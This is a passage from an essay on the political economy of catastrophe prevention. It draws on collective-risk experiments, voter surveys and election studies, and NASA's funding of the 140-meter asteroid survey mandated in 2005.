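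The effect may also be small compared with ordinary impatience. Growiec and Prettner report that economic models typically discount the future by about 5 percent a year, and that people in experiments discount it by about 33 percent on average. At 5 percent, the world fifty years from now gets 8.7 percent of the weight of the present. An extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year would lower that to 8.3 percent.

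### Fischhoff's objections

Baruch Fischhoff, who studies how people judge risks, reviewed Posner's book in *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005). He praised Posner for treating many improbable catastrophes as one cumulative problem and for using economics to inform decisions rather than dictate them. But he thought the main argument had a basic weakness. In his view, Posner passed rather quickly over how anyone can know that society is doing too little about some of these risks and too much about others if nobody knows how big they are.

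Fischhoff was also uneasy about Posner's use of psychology. Posner's conclusions often differed from Fischhoff's own reading of the research, and Posner seemed to treat sources of very different quality as equals. Fischhoff wanted outsiders to distinguish, say, a statistical summary of all the studies on a topic from an essay by a nonscientist. Wiener's review cites a finding that complicates Posner's argument, though Posner mentioned it himself. Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others had found that people sometimes overstate rare and dreaded risks and neglect routine ones, so people don't simply ignore small probabilities.

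Much of Posner's argument doesn't depend on psychology. The minister in the warning-system example can understand probability perfectly and still gain by doing nothing. Countries can also free ride on one another without anyone making a mistake.

Unknown risks are a harder problem, but some decisions don't require a precise probability. Suppose a warning system costs $10 million a year and would save 50,000 people in a great tsunami. If such a tsunami comes once a century, the system saves an average of 500 lives a year at $20,000 each. If it comes only once every 500 years, the cost is still only $100,000 per life. Asteroid risk is also fairly well understood, because astronomers can track the objects and study old craters. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, strongly criticized Posner's cost-benefit calculations but still found a clear case for doing more about asteroids.

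There is no comparable record for engineered pandemics or disasters caused by AI, so Fischhoff's question remains a serious one for these hazards. The theory of neglect doesn't resolve it, because politicians may have poor incentives to fund a program that wouldn't be worth funding anyway.

### Neglect as a reasonable choice

Low spending could also be a sensible response to uncertain threats and competing needs. Wiener noted that the lower the probability people are willing to consider, the more catastrophes they can imagine. A government can't pay to prevent all of them. Posner's threshold of attention may therefore be a reasonable way to set priorities, at least if officials set it at roughly the right level.

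The economists Martin and Pindyck (2014) made a stronger version of this argument in *Averting Catastrophes*. They found that a society shouldn't necessarily prevent every catastrophe, even if preventing each one would be worth the cost on its own. Each program leaves the society with less money, so the next one requires a greater sacrifice. So a good case for spending more on each of ten neglected dangers doesn't show that a government should fund all ten.

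More money may achieve little. Posner stressed that even if a bioterror attack would do enormous damage, a government might already have taken every useful precaution. Some precautions also create new dangers. Hiring more people for biodefense increases the number who know how to carry out an attack. Wiener pointed out that a botched attempt to deflect an asteroid could break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth.

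Waiting can also be reasonable, because governments may learn more about a danger and find cheaper ways to reduce it. But waiting leaves less time to act, and Posner observed that building an asteroid defense in one year would cost far more than building it over ten.

These arguments are good reasons not to treat every small budget as a failure. They are much less convincing as a defence of leaving an Indian Ocean coast without sirens, which were cheap, used known technology and would also have been useful against smaller tsunamis. They also do not explain well why a government would order an asteroid survey and then not pay for it, since it could have declined to order the survey if it considered it a low priority.

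### What the explanations predict

If Posner or Wiener is right, spending should jump after a disaster, fade over time, and rise when a program also serves a local or present interest. A disaster gives politicians a reason to expect blame if it happens again, and everyone else an example to remember. The effect may extend to similar dangers. Posner reported that the tsunami increased interest in asteroid defense, partly because an asteroid landing in the ocean could cause a tsunami. According to Zeckhauser, many more people began to worry about asteroids after a 1994 collision on Jupiter, although it harmed nobody on Earth.

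A reasonable government would also learn from a disaster, but usually not very much. Suppose officials think the yearly chance of a great tsunami is equally likely to be 1 percent or 2 percent, so their average estimate is 1.5 percent. If a tsunami strikes in the next year, they should raise the estimate to about 1.67 percent. After ten more years without one, they should lower it only to about 1.64 percent. This might justify a slightly larger budget that then stays almost level. It wouldn't justify tripling the budget and cutting it back a few years later, unless the disaster had revealed something important about how to prevent the next one.

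Funding for a program that serves a present interest is harder to interpret. A vaccine factory that also makes seasonal flu shots is worth more than one that sits idle between pandemics, so even a reasonable government would favour it. Neglect is the better explanation if a small side benefit, such as jobs in an influential legislator's district, brings a large increase in funding.

The explanations differ more clearly about what would help between disasters:

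| Explanation | What should raise spending | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Short terms of office | Longer terms, or agencies whose staff expect to stay for decades | A harmless near miss, if voters ignore it |
| Lack of experience | A vivid disaster or near miss, even a harmless one | Longer terms during which nothing happens |
| Impatience caused by extinction risk | Convincing evidence that a remedy works | Warnings that come without a remedy |
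| Reasonable priorities | Evidence that the danger is greater or prevention cheaper | A disaster about as likely as experts had thought |

More than one explanation may be true, and a jump in spending after a disaster is consistent with both Posner's and Wiener's. A harmless near miss is a better test, as long as voters pay it little attention. If officials who have studied it ask for more money, lack of experience was probably the reason they hadn't asked before. If they change nothing, their short terms in office are the more likely reason. Posner's argument also depends on voters punishing politicians for being unprepared more than they reward them for preparing, which surveys and election results can test.

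## Laboratory games about shared protection

Olson and Hirshleifer both assumed that people tend to contribute less when they can leave protection to somebody else. Economists can test this by paying volunteers to play a game in which each player can keep some money or give it up for the good of the group. The experimenter can change one rule at a time and see how players respond, which nobody can do with real asteroids or epidemics.

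### Two players and three rules

Hirshleifer tested his theory with the economist Glenn Harrison in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer 1989). They started from the observation that people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts. They tested whether Hirshleifer's three rules could help explain this, since he expected the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods.

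In one version of the experiment, two players moved in turn. Suppose a good is worth 10 to each player and costs 6. If one payment is enough, the first player can pay nothing, because the second will then gain 4 by paying. If both must pay, the first player can safely pay, because the second will then gain 4 by paying too, as in the disease example. The players' choices strongly confirmed the theory's predictions for all three rules.

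In the other version, the players submitted sealed bids, so neither knew what the other would give. Harrison and Hirshleifer found that these players made only partial progress toward the theoretical ideal. Seeing what others have contributed therefore seems to matter, and countries can see some kinds of protection more easily than others. They can easily see another country's new telescope but have difficulty judging how quickly its clinics would notice a new disease.

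Two players are the easiest case for a weakest-link good. According to Gillet and Van Vugt, who studied whether leaders help in weakest-link games, Hirshleifer's prediction did well with two or three players but less well with more.

### Why large groups slide to the lowest effort

In 1990, the economists Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published an experiment that showed how serious the trouble could be. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes it in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to each other. In each round, a student earned this many dollars:

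0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

If everyone chose an effort of 7, each student earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. After each round, the experimenters normally announced only the lowest effort.

The students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 percent had dropped to an effort level of 1. When the experimenters then made effort free, 84 percent chose 7 in the first round and 96 percent did by the fifth. The students evidently understood that high effort was better for everyone. When the experimenters brought back the cost, 84 percent dropped to 1 within five rounds.

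Some of the students then played in pairs for the same payoffs. When they kept the same partner, 90 percent reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When they changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend.

Group size matters so much because one low choice lowers the payoff of everyone who chose a higher number. A student who chooses 1 is guaranteed $0.70. If everyone else will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 pays more on average only if there is more than a 50 percent chance that they all choose 7. A student in a pair therefore needs to be only about 50 percent confident in one partner, while a student in a group of fifteen needs to be about 95 percent confident in each of the other fourteen, if they choose independently.

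Crawford calls this doubt about other people's choices strategic uncertainty. It differs from free riding because a student who made less effort than the rest of the group would have earned more by matching them. Strategic uncertainty may keep a large weakest-link group from ever reaching the ideal equilibrium that Varian found for identical members.

The slide also depended on the weakest-link rule. In a related experiment, the three economists based the payoff on the group's median effort, and groups of nine settled near their starting median. A few careless members do much less harm when protection doesn't depend on the least careful one. Some economists think coordination failures like the one in Texas are the exception, both inside and outside the laboratory. Governments can also talk to each other, which these students couldn't.

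### Losing everything together

The Texas students could earn less by coordinating badly, but they didn't risk anything like a catastrophe. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) added that risk in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They gave six students €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept whatever money they had left; otherwise, they risked losing all of it.

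Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk. When the chance of losing everything was 90 percent, five groups reached the target. At 50 percent, only one did, and at 10 percent none did.

The students had good reason to give less when the risk was lower, so their lower contributions don't show that people neglect small risks. A student who gave a fair share of the target, €20, kept €20 for certain if the group reached it. If nobody contributed, each student would have an average of €4 at 90 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. At 10 percent, even a group that cooperated perfectly would do better on average by ignoring the target, and at 50 percent the two choices were equally good on average. Contributing had the higher average payoff only at 90 percent, so only that game tested whether groups would pay for protection that was clearly worth the price.

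The half of those groups that failed came close to the target. A group that raises €115 has paid almost the full price and gets no protection, whereas half an asteroid survey still finds many of the asteroids. A survey also costs far less than half of what a country owns, so a low probability of an impact is a much weaker reason to refuse to pay for it.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

The students in Milinski's game knew that €120 would protect them. To test his argument about unknown thresholds, Barrett ran an experiment with Astrid Dannenberg on groups of ten, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). In the basic game, each group had to contribute 150 of its 200 tokens or every member would suffer a loss, and 80 percent of groups did so. When the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200, the average group gave about half as much, and the success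 rate fell to 7 percent. But groups still cooperated when they knew the threshold and were uncertain only about the size of the loss.

The difference comes from how much one player's contribution matters. Suppose a token costs 50 cents to give, and missing the threshold costs each player €15. If the group is on course to give exactly the 150 tokens required, a player who keeps one saves 50 cents and loses €15. If the loss could instead be anything from €10 to €20, it still averages €15, so the player has the same reason to contribute. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 tokens, giving one reduces the player's expected loss by only about 15 cents. That is less than the token costs, so the player keeps it, for the same reason as the three countries that faced an unknown threshold.

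Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, also found that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, while uncertainty about the threshold generally made groups less successful. Groups did worst when players didn't know how likely each possible threshold was, which economists call ambiguity. Real catastrophes are probably closer to this case, since governments have no list of possible thresholds and their probabilities. Groups coped better if members signalled early that they would contribute and share the burden fairly.

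In 2024, economists reported on an experiment in Vienna that combined an unknown threshold with a weakest-link rule. It involved 580 university students in groups of ten, and the loss was again €15 each. Under one rule, the group's total had to reach the threshold, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's game. Under the other, every member had to reach a threshold one-tenth as large. Before choosing, the students told each other what they planned to give, but they didn't have to keep their word. The average chances of success were:

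| What the students knew | Group total counted | Smallest contribution counted |
|---|---|---|
| The exact threshold | 60% | 90% |
| A narrow range of possible thresholds | 74% | 46% |
| A wide range of possible thresholds | 50% | 15% |

When the students knew the threshold, the weakest-link rule worked very well, because everyone could see how much they had to give and that nobody could make up for them. Uncertainty about it hardly changed the average contribution, but a few students gave little or nothing. With the wide range, about 5 percent gave nothing. At that rate, about 40 percent of random groups of ten would include at least one such student. The observed share was similar, as 40 percent of these groups had no chance of success because at least one member had given too little. Outbreak detection may be a similar problem, since nobody knows how good the weakest countries' surveillance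 needs to be.

The results for the group total are harder to reconcile with the earlier ones. In Vienna, the wide range reduced the chance of success only from 60 to 50 percent, far less than the collapse that Barrett and Dannenberg found. With about ten groups in each version, the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate effect, but it probably would have detected one as large as theirs.

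One likely explanation is that the Vienna students mostly kept their promises. In a 2014 experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, players promised about as much as the Vienna students but gave only about half of what they promised. Those players had played five practice rounds, in which they may have learned not to trust each other, while the Vienna students had no practice. Governments have decades of experience with each other's broken promises, so the 2014 result may better predict how they would behave.

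Promises still seem to help. The Vienna students first played a round without being able to communicate, and only 30 percent of groups reached a known threshold under either rule. With the wide range, the average chance of success in that round was 37 percent when the total counted and 2 percent when the smallest contribution counted.

Threatening to exclude people may also help. *Excludability* (Croson, Fatas and colleagues, 2015) tested this threat in games with all three kinds of rule and found that it could raise contributions. A group of countries could use the threat with a shared vaccine stockpile, but not with asteroid deflection.

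### A model of how protection gets started

Some recent work on collective risk uses mathematics and computer calculations instead of human players. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which strategies that earn more become more common. Some members pay extra for a protective system, such as a disease surveillance network, that works only once enough of them have joined.

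In this model, paying the extra cost is worthwhile only if a member is likely enough to complete the quorum. Suppose a disaster that would cost each member 100 has a 60 percent chance of happening, and the system would halve that chance. The member who completes the quorum then avoids an average loss of 30. But if a member has only a 10 percent chance of completing it, joining is worth 3, less than the cost of 5.

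When almost nobody has joined, the chance of completing the quorum is close to zero. Making the system more effective therefore doesn't attract the first members, although it can help sustain the system once enough people take part. This result depends on strategies spreading only according to what they earn. Real people sometimes go first to encourage others, as the early signals in Dannenberg's experiment suggest, so the model can't show that a real surveillance network would fail to get started.

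### Spending other people's money

In most of these games, the players pay for protection themselves, whereas a government minister pays for it with taxpayers' money. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) describes a game closer to politics, in which representatives decide for their groups. Group members could re-elect or replace their representative after each game. They tended to choose selfish players, who gave little and left fairer players to make up almost all of the difference. Voters may therefore reward a leader who gets other countries to pay for protection, at least if those countries give in.

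Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Who Saves us From Risk?*, also let one person handle the group's money in three experiments with 704 participants. Groups of four put money into a pool, and one member, the agent, chose a card that either tripled or halved it. The agent then took some of the money and split the rest equally among the other three. In the first session of the first experiment, agents took more than an equal share 81 percent of the time after a win but only 51 percent of the time after a loss. They took less than an equal share after 16 percent of losses.

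Groups with a member who was generous after losses kept investing more, although this could partly be because generous people ended up together. The second experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning participants to simulated partners. By the last round, those with one generous partner invested an average of 5.25 units, compared with 3.46 for those whose partners were all selfish. So people may be more willing to fund something risky if they trust whoever manages the money. But Zhang's agents divided what remained after a gamble and could not spend money to prevent the loss.

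The stakes in all of these games were small. Students in the Texas experiment could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in about two hours, and Milinski's players had €40 to lose. Larger stakes might make people more careful about a catastrophe, but they would also make it more tempting to let others pay. The dangers were also much more likely than most real ones. Even Milinski's lowest risk was 10 percent, far higher than the chance of a civilization-ending asteroid strike this century.

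These games also can't test Posner's argument about short terms of office. A player who refuses to pay usually learns the result before leaving the laboratory, and so do the people who elected Milinski's representatives.

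## Surveys and election data: do voters want and reward prevention?

In mid-2023, the Pew Research Center asked 10,329 American adults to rate nine NASA tasks as a top priority, important but a lower priority, not too important, or something NASA should not do. Monitoring asteroids that could hit the Earth ranked first, and sending astronauts to the Moon or Mars ranked last (Kennedy and Tyson 2023, *Americans' Views of Space*).

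| Task | Top priority, 2018 | Top priority, 2023 | Republicans, 2023 | Democrats, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor asteroids | 62% | 60% | 57% | 64% |
| Monitor the climate | 63% | 50% | 30% | 69% |
| Send astronauts to the Moon | 13% | 12% | 13% | 12% |
| Send astronauts to Mars | 18% | 11% | 10% | 12% |

Even among the third of respondents who had heard nothing about NASA in the past year, 53 percent called asteroid monitoring a top priority. This is compatible with Wiener's claim that people overlook disasters they can't remember, because the question reminded respondents of the danger.

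NASA's budget looks very different. Axios' *By the numbers* (2018) reports that a congressional deal that year put $4.8 billion toward technology for sending people to the Moon and Mars. The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025) notes that planetary defense received less than 1 percent of NASA's 2024 budget. Members of Congress have heard the poll results, since the chairman of the House space subcommittee quoted Pew's figures at a hearing in May 2025. At the same hearing, a NASA official said the agency didn't have the money for another mission to the asteroid Apophis before it passes close to Earth in 2029.

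### Why a popular cause can lack a constituency

Pew's respondents each rated seven or eight tasks and, on average, called about two and a half of them a top priority. They didn't have to choose a program to cut or a tax to raise. A respondent could also think that asteroid monitoring is vital and that NASA already spends enough on it, so the poll doesn't show that 60 percent of Americans want a bigger asteroid budget.

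Elections make it even harder to act on such a preference, because each voter has one vote to cover every issue. Suppose 1.2 million of a state's 2 million voters call asteroid monitoring a top priority, but only 200 would change their vote over it. Suppose also that 10,000 people in the state build parts for a Moon rocket, and 2,000 of them would vote against a senator who cut it. The senator would lose ten times as many votes by cutting the rocket as by cutting asteroid monitoring.

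### How voters responded to disaster spending

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combines county results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending records. It covers every state except Alaska, which doesn't report votes by county. The study counts programs that help after a disaster as relief. Most of this help was direct payments, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness included flood control, firefighter training and hurricane planning. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

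For each county and election, they estimated this equation:

V = county + year + aD + bR + cP + dV₀

V is the percentage of the vote won by the president's party, and V₀ is its percentage in the previous election. D is damage, R is relief spending and P is preparedness spending, each totaled over the three years before the election and measured as ln(1 + dollars per person). The county term accounts for whatever stays the same about a county, such as its position on a hurricane coast. The year term accounts for anything that affects the whole country, such as a recession. So b and c measure whether the president's party did unusually well in a county when that county received an unusual amount of money.

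They estimated b at 0.454. If relief rises from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gains 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points. That is roughly $27,000 of relief per extra vote. They estimated c at −0.136, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. Even at the top of the 95 percent confidence range, the same increase in preparedness spending would gain the party only about 0.12 points.

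Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not preparedness spending or relief for shared needs such as clearing debris. This fits Olson's theory, since a farmer who receives a check has a personal stake that a resident of a cleaner town lacks. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra couldn't tell whether voters would have rewarded more spending of that kind.

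Voters did not reward presidents even for preparedness projects that began and ended within a single term. This suggests that the lack of reward isn't just a matter of voters crediting the wrong president, as they might when a levee pays off after the president who funded it has left office. Posner thought this delay was part of why politicians neglect prevention. Voters also responded about as strongly to relief over the whole three years as to relief in the final year, so they weren't simply forgetting the earlier spending.

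These results depend on how officials distribute the money. A county received about 1.8 percent more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote it had given the president's party in the previous election. Healy and Malhotra controlled for that earlier vote, but an administration might also send relief to places where it already expects to gain. Gasper and Reeves (2011) found a similar pattern in elections for governor and president from 1970 to 2006. Voters punished leaders for severe weather damage but responded far more to what officials did about it.

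### What a dollar of preparedness saves

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. They reached this figure in four steps:

1. They compared damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles, controlling for relief and earlier damage. One percent more spending went with 0.105 percent less damage.
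2. National damage averaged $47 billion per election cycle, so 1 percent more spending would prevent about $49.4 million of damage.
3. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, and 1 percent of that is $6.7 million. Dividing the savings by the cost gives $7.37 per dollar in a single cycle.
4. They assumed a 4 percent annual interest rate and that preparedness loses 6 percent of its effectiveness each year. The savings in each cycle are then worth about two-thirds as much as those in the one before, and the total comes to about $15.

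The first step is the least certain. Its margin of error alone allows a total anywhere from about $3 to $27. The estimate may also be too high because the government tends to spend more on preparedness in places a disaster has already hit, and those places usually have less damage in the next few years anyway. Controlling for this cut Healy and Malhotra's estimate by about a fifth but may not have removed the whole effect.

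The figure is also an average, as they pointed out. If the first $100 million goes to the most urgent levees and saves $1.5 billion, the next $100 million might save only $300 million, which would still be a good investment. But they counted only damage to property and crops, so the figure leaves out any lives saved. Their estimate can't be applied to asteroid surveys or vaccine stockpiles, because the preparedness programs they studied mostly deal with floods, fires and storms.

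### What people choose when prevention has a price

Voters may want preparedness even if they don't reward it. In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent in the control group gave 48 percent to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino calculated that the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness from 1985 to 2010, which puts preparedness at about 3 percent of the total. However, respondents with no opinion might have split the money evenly.

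Bechtel and Mannino also told a randomly chosen group that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. That group gave preparedness about $5 million more than the control group's average of $44 million. Because the groups were random, they can be fairly confident that the information caused the increase. The increase was modest given the size of the claimed savings, so ignorance of the benefits probably explains only a small part of people's reluctance to fund preparedness.

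Another question was about a dam that would save $20 million each time a river flooded, about once every ten years. When the dam cost $2 million, a tenth of the savings from one flood, more than 30 percent of respondents still opposed it or were indifferent. Other respondents were given a cost of $8 million or $14 million, and the higher costs reduced support. People who had lived through a disaster were no more supportive of preparedness than people who hadn't, which counts somewhat against the idea that neglect comes from lack of experience. The most patient respondents were somewhat more supportive.

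Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, read the dam results more optimistically, since more than 60 percent of respondents supported building the dam. In their own 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 percent wanted to prioritize prevention over relief and 20 percent wanted the reverse. They then described hypothetical governors running for re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programs to spend more on prevention or relief, while others had held spending down to avoid those tax increases and cuts. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It raised the share of respondents who would definitely vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

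These respondents knew exactly what the governor had done, and they didn't have to pay the higher taxes. The survey also defined prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which implies that it works, though real voters may doubt that.

Ballot measures are a tougher test because voters have to pay for what they approve. Gilens and colleagues found eleven referendums on preparing for natural disasters that state legislatures put on general-election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all referendums that legislatures put on general-election ballots over a similar period. One more defeat would have erased the difference, but the results give no sign that voters dislike prevention. In 2006, for example, 64 percent of California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, though the vote came a year after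 Hurricane Katrina, which supporters cited in their ballot argument.

### Can voters trust prevention spending?

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models elections in which politicians know their own motives but voters don't. In this model, fully rational voters can re-elect incumbents at very high rates even though they are certain those incumbents spend too little on prevention.

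A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose half of all towns need a levee, but only each town's mayor knows whether it does. Seventy percent of mayors are honest and build a levee only if the town needs it. The other 30 percent are crooked and always build one, because they get kickbacks from the builder. If a levee goes up, the chance that the mayor is crooked is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35), or about 46 percent. A randomly chosen challenger has only a 30 percent chance of being crooked, so voters should replace the mayor. Honest mayors who want to keep their jobs will therefore leave needed levees unbuilt. Voters know this but still have no better way to keep out crooked mayors.

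This would help explain why voters reward direct payments, since a farmer can easily check whether the money arrived. There is less evidence that people consciously distrust prevention. Gilens and colleagues' respondents didn't find the risk of corruption an especially strong reason to prefer relief, and Bechtel and Mannino found that trust in politicians only weakly predicted support for preparedness. But neither survey asked people to judge a real project from a politician whose motives they doubted.

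### Support after COVID-19

In 2021, Gilens and colleagues also asked about pandemics. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government said that the government had spent too little on pandemic preparations before COVID-19 and that it should prioritize pandemic prevention over pandemic relief. These answers probably overstate what people would give up to prepare for the next disaster, because it is easier to support preparations for one that has already happened.

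The researchers surveyed another 2,104 Americans in the fall of 2023, when people were paying less attention to the pandemic. Support for more prevention spending had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, about twice the drop in support for more relief. Posner and Wiener would expect some decline, but most of the support remained. Respondents still preferred prevention to relief, and they supported it about as strongly for public health disasters as for natural ones. It is harder to tell whether this support would win votes, because the referendums that Gilens and colleagues examined didn't cover pandemics.

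### Wanting prevention without noticing it

The surveys and election results are compatible if most voters like prevention but never hear about it. Pew's poll shows only what people favor when asked. In the experiment with hypothetical governors, people also said they would reward prevention if they knew about it. Healy and Malhotra measured what presidents gained from real spending that many voters had probably never noticed. If hearing about the spending makes a voter 10 percentage points more likely to support the president's party, but only one voter in a hundred hears about it, the party gains 0.1 points, too little for Healy and Malhotra to have detected.

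Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short told officials that a backlash was unlikely if the spending wasn't wasteful, had support from both parties and came with a clear explanation of the losses it would prevent. Those conditions are hard for a budget item to meet, and spending that avoids a backlash may still not win votes.

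Voters might reward prevention more when it is publicized. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for Project Impact, which brought local businesses and community leaders into disaster planning. Healy and Malhotra found that between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did about 1.9 points better in those counties than their results elsewhere would suggest. But the agency chose the communities, so other differences between the counties could explain the gain.

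Public attention can also fade quickly. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents listed repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The questions were worded differently, which accounts for some of the drop, and people may have worried less as repairs went ahead. Even so, politicians had perhaps two years to win credit for better levees.

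## Budget records: the 2005 mandate to find 140-meter asteroids

Most Americans say in polls that watching for asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. Budget records show how much Congress and successive presidents have been willing to spend on it.

Before the 2005 mandate, Congress had ordered a smaller search. In 1998 it directed NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 1 kilometer across within ten years. The House Appropriations Committee provided $1.6 million for fiscal year 1999 (October 1998 through September 1999). NASA used the money for multiyear grants, but Congress left the item out of later bills, and NASA had to pay the grants from other programs, according to the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies*. The search still came close to its goal after about a decade because existing telescopes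 could find most objects of that size.

### How the order lost its money

At a House hearing in October 2002, three years before Congress gave NASA the mandate, the NASA scientist David Morrison proposed looking next for objects that could kill millions of people. Edward Weiler, who ran space science at NASA, thought a wider search was premature. He added that if astronomers did it from the ground, NASA should have no part in it, because its main job was space missions. Both men's statements appear in the House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005), the committee's report on the bill that led to the mandate.

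Representative Dana Rohrabacher introduced that bill in 2004, when it did not pass, and again in March 2005. It covered objects of 100 meters or more and authorized $20 million for each of fiscal years 2006 and 2007. The committee added its view that the goal should be to find 90 percent of them within fifteen years. In *George E. Brown Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act*, Waters, Ramirez-Branum and Cammarata (2005) of the Congressional Budget Office put the bill's cost at $40 million by adding up the authorized sums. They did not estimate what it would cost to find 90 percent of the objects.

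The House then put the text of the bill into a larger one covering all of NASA, as SpaceNews reported. After the House and Senate agreed on a joint version in December 2005, the survey became one section of the US Congress's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act of 2005*. The minimum size had risen to 140 meters, and the 90 percent goal and the deadline were now law. But the section, as printed in the US Code, includes neither the $20 million a year nor any other sum for the survey. Another part of the act authorized money for NASA's work in 2007 and 2008, which NASA could have spent on asteroids only by choosing them over its other projects.

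Losing the $20 million probably mattered less than it seems. Even if Congress had appropriated the full $40 million, the money would have covered only a small part of the job, since the telescope NASA is now building to finish the survey will cost about $1.6 billion. Still, $20 million was more than five times what NASA was spending on the search in a typical year, and it would have given supporters a figure to hold Congress to. The enacted law also required NASA to run a survey but made finding 90 percent of the objects only a goal, so a slow survey arguably complied.

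In the analysis of options it sent Congress in March 2007, NASA assumed it would begin acquiring new telescopes or spacecraft that October, but no such work began. The National Research Council found that NASA was again taking money from other programs because no new funds had been requested or appropriated for the goal. The teams running the three existing search programs said they could not reach the goal with their telescopes. Better management could not have made up for this, because the teams needed equipment that could detect fainter objects and cover more of the sky each night.

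### What NASA spent, and on what

NASA's planetary defense budget covers finding near-Earth objects and preparing to deflect them or limit the damage. The figures below are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The figures through 2019 come from Dreier's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019), the 2023 figures from the NASA Office of Inspector General, and the 2024 and 2028 figures from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary*.

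| Fiscal year | Total | Spacecraft | Searching, tracking and other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | none | 3.7 |
| 2011 | 7.8 | none | 7.8 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | none | 20.4 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | none | 40.5 |
| 2016 | 50.0 | 6.4 (DART) | 43.6 |
| 2018 | 76.0 | 41.0 (DART) | 35.0 |
| 2019 | 157.0 | 98.0 (DART) | 59.0 |
| 2023 | 135.5 | 90.0 (NEO Surveyor) | 45.5 |
| 2024 | 296.7 | 255.7 (NEO Surveyor) | 41.0 |
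| 2026 | at least 300 | 300.0 (NEO Surveyor) | 38.0 requested |
| 2028, as planned in 2025 | 81.0 | 37.1 (NEO Surveyor) | 44.0 |

The row for 2025 is missing because the White House left that year's actual spending out of its 2027 budget request. The Planetary Society's *Missing funding data* describes the omission as a historic departure. The Inspector General's auditors put the search program alone at $41 million in 2025.

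The 2024 total was about 80 times the 2009 total and about 1.2 percent of NASA's budget, slightly more than the under 1 percent that The Space Review reported. NEO Surveyor is a space telescope designed to find the objects that Congress had asked for. DART tested whether a collision could change an asteroid's path and did nothing to find those objects. Therefore, no more than $59 million of the $157 million that NASA had for planetary defense in 2019 went toward the survey.

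The last column hardly grew, apart from a rise around 2019, going from $40.5 million in 2014 to $41 million in 2024 while consumer prices rose by roughly a third. This money pays for the ground telescopes that search for asteroids, the centers that calculate their orbits, and the follow-up observations needed to tell whether a new asteroid is dangerous. Nearly all the budget growth over those ten years went to the two spacecraft.

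### Did the money follow the danger?

Dreier is chief of space policy at the Planetary Society, a nonprofit that campaigns for space exploration. The arguments for an asteroid survey were much the same in 2010 as in 2005, so he looked for political reasons why the money arrived when it did. He thinks the budget grew mainly because asteroids became useful for other purposes.

In 2009, a White House panel called NASA's plan to return astronauts to the Moon unsustainable and suggested that they visit an asteroid on the way to more distant destinations. The next budget request raised funding for asteroid observations from $3.8 million to about $20 million and described asteroids partly as "destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system". For 2014, NASA proposed moving a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon so that astronauts could explore it. It also asked to double the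 money for observations, partly to find a suitable asteroid.

The next jump came when Congress paid for DART in 2017 and 2018, before NASA had formally proposed the mission. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed DART, was finishing a spacecraft to study the Sun and had no other planetary mission of its own lined up. Dreier thought the laboratory's need for work was the likely reason for Congress's sudden interest.

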